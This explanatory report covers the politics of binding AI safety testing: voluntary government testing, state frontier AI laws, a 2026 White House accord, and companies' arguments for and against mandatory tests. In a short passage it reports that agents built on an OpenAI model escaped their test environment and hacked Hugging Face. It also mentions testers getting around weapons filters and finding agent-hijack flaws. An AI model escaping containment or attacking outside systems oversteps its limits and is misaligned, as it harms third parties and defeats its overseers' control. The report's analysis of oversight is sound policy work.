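# Political and social obstacles to binding AI safety testing requirements

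## What is a binding AI safety test, and who requires one?

An AI safety test is a structured attempt to find out what an AI model can do or how it behaves, early enough to act on the answer. The companies that build the most capable models run most of these tests themselves. Two public bodies, one American and one British, run others with the companies' consent. A test is binding when a law requires it and lets authorities fine or stop a developer that skips it. Binding tests were still rare in December 2026.

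In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

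According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It studies and tests models before and after release, but it is not a regulator and has no power over whether a model is released.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the frontier moves, a law needs a criterion for which models it covers. California's 2025 law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), uses capability instead. The director of the National Security Agency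 decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking skill. A developer can therefore tell from its own records whether California's law applies to it, but has to ask the government whether the order does.

An evaluation is the test itself. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four subjects for the institute's early evaluations. They would cover the help a model might give criminals or weapons makers, and harm to society, such as manipulation and bias. They would also test whether a model's safeguards withstand attempts to break them, and whether the model shows abilities that could lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself without their help.

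AISI's work on Mythos, an Anthropic model, illustrates this in practice. The institute tested how far the model could get in attacking a corporate network, a task it had divided into 32 steps and that would take a person about 20 hours. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that Mythos could complete the whole attack "with some degree of reliability". A model that can answer questions about hacking may still be unable to carry out 32 steps in sequence, and only a test of this kind shows whether it can.

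AISI's test of Mythos was an independent evaluation, meaning that someone other than the developer carried it out. AISI is a British public body, but a private auditor could also do this kind of evaluation. The test also counts as pre-deployment testing, since Anthropic had not released Mythos to the general public. No part of it was binding. Anthropic had decided by itself to hold the model back and offer it only to a select group of organisations, and AISI's result confirmed the company's own findings.

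Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. A rule that takes effect only at public release does not cover harm that starts during internal deployment. In summer 2026, for example, agents built on an OpenAI model escaped from their test environment during one of the company's own evaluations, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a machine learning company, as Rough describes.

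### Four choices in any rule

Two laws that both "require testing" can have very little in common, because lawmakers have to decide who does the testing, when it happens, what access the testers get, and what happens after a bad result.

The cheapest option is to have developers run the tests, since they know their models and already employ the people needed. But outsiders then have to take the results on trust, and the UK government complained in 2023 that neither governments nor anyone else outside the companies could verify them. A law can instead require testing by private auditors or public officials. Officials have the clear advantage of access to secrets. Judging whether a model gives useful help with a weapon is hard without knowing how people build the weapon, and states do not share that knowledge widely.

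California requires a report before a developer deploys a new frontier model, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Illinois, which passed its own law in July 2026, will require an annual audit, so a model may not be audited until months after its public release. A law can also set an earlier deadline, when a developer's own staff start using the model. Illinois takes a small step towards this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

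Access is the most technical of the four choices, and probably the easiest to get wrong. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who sees only the public version learns how well the refusals work, but much less about what a person who got around them could do. For this reason, NIST reports, developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's agreements also allow tests in classified settings. A company has good reason to be nervous about handing over such a version, so the June order provides for protections against leaks, disloyal insiders and theft of intellectual property.

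A bad test result may have no consequences, or it may lead to a published report, a notice to an agency, a fine, or an order to withhold the model. Lawmakers can fairly easily write a law that punishes a developer for failing to test, but it is much harder to write one that stops a developer whose model tested badly, because they have to decide how bad is too bad. For example, they would have to decide whether a model fails if it completes the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. AISI's founders avoided setting such a threshold, and their institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. Three years later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, starting with the lack of a definition of acceptable harm.

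### Five steps, one model

Most rules and proposals fit somewhere on a ladder of five steps, which runs from the least to the most control over the developer:

1. The developer makes a voluntary commitment.
2. The developer must publish its own safety practices.
3. The developer must carry out its own tests.
4. The developer must admit independent testers.
5. The developer needs approval before release.

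Suppose a fictional company, Alder, has just trained a model called Kestrel, and Alder's engineers suspect Kestrel can break into a corporate network about as well as Mythos could.

On step one, Alder chooses whether to share Kestrel for testing and how to respond to the results. It can sign an agreement with CAISI, and it can also use the voluntary framework in the June order, which gives the government a model for up to 30 days before the developer passes it to "other trusted partners", meaning selected early users and not the public. If CAISI's testers raise concerns, Alder can delay Kestrel, add safeguards or release it on schedule, and next year it can stop sharing its models. The government can also revise the arrangement. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic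 and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

Step two requires Alder to post on its website a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and to publish a report on Kestrel before release. California's SB 53 takes this approach. It also requires companies to send risk assessments to the state's emergency office and report critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). The law largely lets the company decide what its safety document contains. An analysis for the California State Assembly said an earlier draft set no particular standards for developers' plans. Alder must do what its document says, so a promise to test Kestrel's hacking skills would be binding, but a vaguer document would require less of the company.

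Step three removes that freedom to be vague. The statute now requires Alder to test Kestrel for serious dangers, whatever Alder's own document promises, and to keep a record. Alder still designs, runs and marks the test. If its engineers give Kestrel too little time or poor tools, the score will be too low, and a reader of the report may have no way of telling. Evaluators then underestimate what the system can do, a problem the UK government called the "evaluation-capability gap" in 2023 and listed as one for its new institute to work on.

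At step four, Alder must give outside testers access to Kestrel. They could run the network attack again, perhaps on a version without safeguards, and Alder could not edit their findings. Alder could still release the model the next morning, unless the law attached some consequence to the result.

The audit required by the Illinois law falls short of step four. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that the audit concerns compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The auditor would check whether Alder had followed its own framework and would not have to test Kestrel, so Alder would pass even if that framework were weak, as long as it had followed it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, likewise describes audits of companies against "their own standards".

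Before step five, Alder can release Kestrel unless somebody stops it. At step five, it must wait for approval, as a drug company does with a new medicine. Each week that a slow or understaffed regulator delays approval is a week without sales. An opinion piece from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can also extract concessions that have nothing to do with safety.

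The ladder ranks rules by how much control a developer gives up, and a high step does not guarantee good testing. A government can require approval but test carelessly or hardly at all.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

On paper, US federal policy is at step one, and the June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Within weeks, however, the administration revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, until July 1, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies at the administration's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls this a de facto licensing regime, meaning that developers need the government's consent although no statute requires it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*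 (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the other side of American politics, which makes it harder to dismiss as partisan.

Developers also have trouble finding out what the government expects of them. In August, a White House official said the administration had settled the details of its voluntary cybersecurity tests (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not even tell which models it covered.

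Three states have partly filled the gap Congress left. Illinois followed California and New York and was the first to require an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The European Union's rules are harder to classify. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the laws of California and New York, as rules under which developers assess themselves and disclose what they find. That is fair but incomplete, because the Act also requires evaluation of models that pose what it calls systemic risk, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to run its own evaluations. According to the James Madison Institute, China has turned a registration process into a licensing regime, with a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may say. The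 institute is arguing against American licensing, so it has a reason to put the comparison sharply. Controlling what a chatbot may say is also a different aim from finding out whether a model can attack a network.

| Government | Position in December 2026 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Voluntary testing and no statute, though officials have held models back | 1 on paper, at times 5 in practice |
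| US states | California, New York and Illinois require published frameworks and reports; Illinois adds compliance audits from 2028 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law; AISI tests models if developers agree | 1 |
| European Union | Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk; the Commission may also test | 3, with part of 4 |
| China | Public AI services must pass a government registration process | 5, with much weight on content |

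### Opposition differs by step

The same company or institute will often accept one step and oppose the next, so asking whether it is for or against testing is too coarse. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach of the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But when the government limited access to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). These positions are compatible because OpenAI can publish a framework and still control its release dates, which it could not do under a government access process.

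Anthropic believes a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objects to the improvised way officials removed Fable, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, criticises licensing. It argues that standards should grow out of the industry's experience, and warns that a licence could protect big companies from newcomers. Ball and Frazier favour two or three weeks of government testing before release, as long as it stays voluntary, and they recommend it to developers as the best way to keep compulsory testing "off the table".

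The British MPs want changes at several steps at once. The ten gaps they identify include the lack of a legal right of access to models, which belongs to step four, and the lack of any power to restrict or halt a release, which is close to step five. In New York, the dispute narrowed to one clause, an audit requirement much like the one in Illinois. Legislators first passed it, then dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, but they kept the duty to publish.

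## How well has voluntary testing worked?

Voluntary testing has given the American and British governments early access to many of the most capable models, and developers have fixed serious faults that government testers found. It has been much less reliable when a developer was in a hurry. Since 2023, companies have cut tests to a week, published safety reports late and rewritten their promises, usually without breaking any law.

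### What each side gets

A developer that submits a model to CAISI or AISI gets free testing from specialists, some of whom can draw on classified knowledge. It can also tell customers and politicians that a government has examined its model. In return, officials learn what the model can do before it is released, so they have time to warn banks or electricity companies about a new kind of attack. Either side can end the arrangement, so neither has given up much.

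Ending voluntary testing would hurt the testers more than the company. Suppose Alder, the fictional company from the previous section, offers CAISI five days with Kestrel, and CAISI's staff want a month. They can argue for more time, but if they turn the offer down, they learn nothing and Alder releases Kestrel anyway, so they take the five days. They may also hesitate to publish a harsh report, since Alder will decide whether they see its next model. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. Alder risks some credibility if it walks away, and perhaps more than credibility now that officials have held back Fable and GPT-5.6, but how much it risks depends on the administration's attitude at the time.

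Developers and testers also both have reason to be wary of a legal duty. Now, a bad result leads to a private conversation and, with luck, a fix. Under a statute, the same result could become evidence in court or grounds for an order, so Alder's lawyers would want to read every message before it went to the testers. The testers could gain a right to only what the statute lists and lose the informal help that makes a test useful. British officials' fear of losing access is a version of this worry.

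### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more companies made the same promise that September, according to a White House fact sheet (2023), and Apple joined in 2024. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

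Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) assessed whether the companies had kept their word. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. A company earned a point for an indicator if its published documents were enough to show that it had done what the excerpt describes. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average across 16 companies was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy to get the whole model, and eleven scored zero in that area.

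This method rewards companies for publishing. A firm that keeps quiet about its excellent security gets a zero, though such secrecy is sometimes sensible. The average also includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which do not build frontier models and had less to report. Some indicators are too easy to meet. One gives a point for advancing AI safety research, which a single decent paper would presumably earn. A point for outside testing would be the same whether the testers had two days or two months. The scores therefore show how often outsiders had no way to check a promise, but not that companies broke nearly half of their promises.

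### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government wanted its own testers to have access to AI models. In November 2023 it held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that leading companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release. The written version, a short statement by the summit's chair, did not specify which models the companies would share, how long before release, or what kind of access testers would get.

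Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only one of the largest developers to have given AISI any access before a release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. A month later the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained of suggestions that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models, and it asked the next government to name any company that had refused. The MPs could hardly make a firmer claim, because AISI did not publish a list of the models it had asked for.

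Access then improved without any change in the law. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested one new model from Anthropic and another from OpenAI before release, and published long reports on both. This showed that voluntary access could achieve more than the MPs' complaint had suggested. But getting this access had taken a year, and the companies had decided when it would start.

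At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies promised only to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate".

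METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Only three had one before the Seoul summit, so the commitments probably pushed several companies to write theirs. One of the twelve, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was a draft. xAI missed its own May deadline for the final version and published it in August.

### CAISI's agreements

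The American government signed its first two testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Under the new agreements, CAISI can evaluate models both before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing after release matters because people keep building tools around a model, and with better tools it can do things it could not do when it was released. Chris Fall, CAISI's director, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that the wider collaborations would help the centre scale its work.

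The best evidence that these arrangements make models safer comes from two company reports in September 2025. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. They let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed both within one business day. Anthropic reported that American and British testers had found ways around the filters meant to stop its models from helping with weapons, and that it had rebuilt part of the system as a result. Both companies had a strong incentive to report successes. Even so, the threat of a fine seems unlikely to have made OpenAI's repair any faster.

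These faults were fairly easy to fix, and a developer that can patch its product in a day has no real reason to object to the testers' findings. A finding that would delay a release for months is harder to accept. Public examples of a developer accepting such a delay because of a government tester's result are hard to find, and because most tests are confidential, outsiders can't know whether the situation has ever come up.

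### Short tests, late reports and changed promises

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o after squeezing its main tests for catastrophic risk into one week, according to employees who spoke to the Washington Post. They said the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. Less than a year earlier, the company had promised the White House that it would test its systems before release. It kept that promise in the literal sense, since it did test GPT-4o before releasing it.

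Outside testers have run into the same problem. METR had three weeks with o3, another OpenAI model, before its release in April 2025. It called this a relatively short time and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days for their tests, while one person who tested GPT-4 two years earlier had six months. Too little time lowers a model's score, as in the Kestrel example, so a rushed evaluation is more likely to make a dangerous model look safe than to make a safe one look dangerous.

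Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety report about three weeks later. It justified the delay by saying the first version was experimental, although the public could already use it. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google maintained that it had honoured them. No one had the authority to settle the dispute, and the commitments are vague enough that a neutral judge might have struggled to decide.

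The most serious case involves a company's internal testing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. CAISI already had an agreement with OpenAI, but an agreement to examine a finished model gives the government little insight into how carefully a company runs its own experiments.

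Developers have also changed their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to allow itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate, and promised regular public reports on risk instead. Both companies cited competition as a reason, and neither needed anyone's permission to make the change. Public promises still have some effect, because journalists and employees notice when a company withdraws one, but that is a mild deterrent for a company that believes its survival is at stake.

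Companies sometimes hold back a model without being ordered to, as Anthropic did with Mythos. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television the next day that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model.

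### The accord of September 2026

On the day of Altman's interview, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should establish:

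- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- a committee of independent directors that oversees the work and receives the reports.

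The accord goes further than the 2023 promises by covering a model's training. In other ways it is weaker than CAISI's agreements. None of its four layers includes access for government testers, and the external auditor must assess a company's controls but need not test the model itself. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them.

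Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the signatories announced no mechanism to enforce it. Trump defended self-policing partly on practical grounds, telling reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is a fairly direct counterexample, though it depended on OpenAI's help.

Industry wrote much of the accord's text. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the accord to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner the week before. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft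 and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign. Microsoft had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, so its decision not to sign the accord is poor evidence that it objects to outside testing itself.

The accord originally had no timetable. In October Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents, as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes. The dates came on December 3, when the White House published a further set of commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

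| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

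Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, while most of the 2023 promises were harder to check. But the companies will write their own minimum standards, and a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against. The audits also have no completion deadline, so a company could meet every deadline in the table without anyone outside it having tested a model.

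### Does voluntary testing delay a law?

Critics suspect that these arrangements take the pressure off lawmakers, and the history gives that suspicion some support. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), and the Biden administration said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a testing law. The 2026 accord again leaves legislation for later, stating that it "may make sense" to codify the four steps "over time". Around the signing, Johnson told reporters that an earlier House task force's legislative proposals had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, and that consensus was elusive.

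That sequence could mean that the promises delayed a law, or that Congress could not have agreed on one anyway. Trump opposed federal legislation both before and after the accord. The idea that promises delay laws also doesn't fit very well with what followed the 2023 promises. Within about three months, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025. California passed its law later that year, while the Seoul commitments were in force.

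The promises may have had more influence on what the laws contain. California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish a safety framework, as the companies had promised to do in Seoul. None of the three states requires outside testing of models, which the Seoul text left to the companies' judgement. Lawmakers seem to have found it easiest to make existing practice compulsory. If so, a voluntary promise can help a law pass but also limit what it requires.

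Defenders of voluntary testing reply, with good reason, that it builds knowledge that a law needs. A legislature writing a testing requirement in 2023 could not have specified anything like AISI's 32-step network attack, and might have written into law a set of exam questions that models would have mastered within a year. Officials also had to learn practical things, such as how to handle a model without safeguards and how long a useful test takes. The question of test length is still open. Fortune (2026) reported that the 30-day limit in Trump's June 2026 order was shorter than some in the industry had expected.

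However, that knowledge has to reach lawmakers to be of help, and only a few of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations are public. There are good security reasons to keep a list of a model's most dangerous abilities secret, but less reason to withhold how many days the testers had, which version of the model they received, or whether the developer acted on the findings. A legislator drafting a testing requirement would want those details.

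Through voluntary testing, officials also learn mainly about developers that agree to it. CAISI has learned how to work with companies that send it their models, answer its questions and sometimes remove safeguards for it. A law would matter most for a company that refused to cooperate, and officials have had little practice testing a model against its developer's wishes.

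## Why do AI companies resist testing rules, and why do some ask for them?

AI companies resist testing rules mainly because the rules could take away their control over release dates. Under a voluntary arrangement, they can cut a test short when a launch is near. OpenAI and Anthropic nonetheless asked for mandatory testing in 2026. Both said the technology had outgrown the existing arrangements. A law would also hold back competitors that test less. Critics suspect the two companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

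### Delay

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks companies should make powerful models safer by testing them and fixing faults quickly, without restricting access from the outset. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he called for Anthropic to offer Mythos to everyone, partly because open models were available anyway. On this view, a month's delay itself creates a safety risk, because the people who defend networks go without the best tool while attackers use whatever they can download.

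Quick fixes work best for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, where one repair protects every customer. But a repair doesn't help a hospital that an attacker broke into the day before, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

Delay also costs a company sales. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. Suppose a new model would add a tenth to sales, and a testing rule holds it back for 30 days:

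$17 billion ÷ 3 months × 0.10 ≈ $0.57 billion

The tenth is only an illustration. Anthropic would receive the money a month late if customers wait for the new model, but may never receive it if they sign up with a competitor. The sum is also revenue, not profit. A test that runs alongside the company's own final checks might add far fewer than 30 days.

American fines are much smaller. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its frontier AI law, and New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the example, the extra sales would cover California's maximum fine for one violation in about 75 minutes. Neither state requires a government test before release, so these fines punish other failures, such as not publishing a safety framework, but they still show how small a penalty legislators have been willing to write into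 law.

The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The EU calculates the fine from the previous year's turnover, so the maximum can lag well behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 3% of yearly turnover would be about $2 billion. At its pace in the third quarter of 2025, when it took in $1.4 billion, the maximum would be about $170 million, less than the delay would defer.

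To limit delays, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would require CAISI to finish each test within a set time and let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI ran late. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines the blueprint closely and points out that the testing requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. Companies would not have to wait indefinitely, but they also could not release a model as soon as CAISI missed its first deadline because of a staff shortage.

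### Trade secrets

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which backs many AI startups, accepts that developers should publish some facts about their models, but not trade secrets or model weights. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm compares the disclosure it favors to a nutrition label. The label would list who built the model, when they released it, what it is for, which languages it supports and the terms of use, but not whether the model can attack a network.

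Companies have a better reason to worry about what they show evaluators. An evaluator may learn Kestrel's size, design and cost, and if the evaluator's computers are less secure than Alder's, the test creates a risk of theft.

To deal with this, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would let developers remove trade secrets from their published reports, while evaluators would read the full versions and use the developers' most capable models. The law would forbid evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential material, and evaluators who received a model without safeguards would need correspondingly strong security.

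Companies may remove too much, however. Khan warns that OpenAI's blueprint lets the developer decide what to withhold, under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan proposes that the developer file an uncensored copy with a regulator and that someone be appointed to settle disputes. Anthropic would have the evaluator say publicly whether the cuts were justified. With protections like these, secrecy is a fairly weak reason to refuse testing altogether, especially as developers already give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards.

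### Conflicting rules

A company that sells one model across the United States does not want each state to test it differently. If New York required one evaluator and Illinois another, the company would have to pay both and wait for the slower one.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. He estimated that replacing state AI laws with a federal standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue, because he expects businesses would adopt AI faster.

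The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for estimating the cost of testing a handful of frontier models. The three states with frontier laws have written fairly similar ones.

The objection is a good argument for a single national test, but not for having no test. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that a federal law could replace state rules on frontier safety, but Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposals. CCIA has been less specific about what it would accept in return for uniform rules.

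### Small firms and open models

Andreessen Horowitz's main objection is the burden on startups, which it calls "Little Tech". In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, the firm argues that audits and assessments take money and staff time that startups lack and their larger rivals have plenty of. It would rather punish people who use AI to commit fraud than make every developer assess whether somebody might. That approach works much better for fraud, where a court can order compensation, than for a biological attack.

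Meta also cited the burden on startups when it opposed an earlier bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, the company added that no benchmarks existed for the bill's safety tests. That objection is now weaker for hacking, where AISI's 32-step network attack gives a fairly clear measure of skill, but Khan finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to speed up its own development.

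Supporters of testing rules usually respond to concerns about small firms by proposing to exempt them. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A university laboratory or a startup that adapts somebody else's model would fall well below these thresholds.

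A startup that succeeds will outgrow its exemption and have to meet the testing requirements. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and tests to a "tollbooth" that a company reaches when it tries to join the frontier. Under Anthropic's spending threshold, a well-funded newcomer might have to pay for testing before it had sold anything. But a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can probably afford an evaluator, so the cost seems unlikely to decide whether it survives. A slow test could hurt it more if it has only one model to sell.

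More than 200 companies and organisations, including Meta, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign it. The signatories argue that open weights let many researchers find and repair weaknesses, while a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They also say that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

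The letter concedes that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This makes a test before release more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because it may be the last chance to act on the result. It also makes a bad result more damaging to the developer. If Kestrel is a closed model, Alder can release it with extra monitoring and tighten the safeguards later. An open-weight developer can't do this, so a power to block dangerous releases would most affect companies like Meta that have given models away.

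### A government veto

Opponents of a veto argue that officials will use it for purposes other than safety. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, a James Madison Institute piece on licensing, Loesel (2026) imagines the conditions for approval changing from one administration to the next. Officials could at first ask whether a model has guardrails against building cyber weapons, and later ask why its answers conflict with federal policy. Loesel prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, which gives officials the information without the power to block a model.

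This is probably the most serious of the five objections, because good testing methods can't fix it. Even if an evaluation were technically perfect, an official could still use it as a reason to delay a company that had annoyed the president.

Anthropic's framework is meant to limit the agency's discretion. Under one of its options, the agency would have to sue a developer rather than punish it directly. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an evaluator who had too little time, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. In an emergency, it could impose a temporary order, which would lapse if a court did not uphold it.

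In June 2026 the administration forced Fable out of public use although no testing statute existed, which also weakens the case for relying on voluntary testing to prevent a veto. Huang, who generally opposes restrictions, said afterwards that officials must be "very specific about the risk" before they set such controls, according to The Express' *Society needs new social norms in the age of AI* (2026). A testing statute could require officials to be specific. But a company could pass the required test and still lose access to the market unless the statute also limited the older powers that officials used against Fable.

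### What each company would accept

OpenAI has changed its position the most. In August 2025 it wrote to California's governor that large firms could absorb the costs of compliance but "early-stage teams often cannot". It also lobbied against the state's frontier AI law. A year later, the month after the break-in at Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen that law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

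On September 9, 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national AI safety requirements. Its chief global affairs officer set out the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The requirements would include common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents. They would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and not to startups. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, and said OpenAI now supported some state bills it had previously declined to endorse. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the request to recent incidents involving the company's own agents.

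Some coverage made the request sound stricter than it was. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists mandatory evaluation gates before deployment among the demands. But the gate in Lehane's post is a check that OpenAI introduced for its own model Astra before wider use inside the company.

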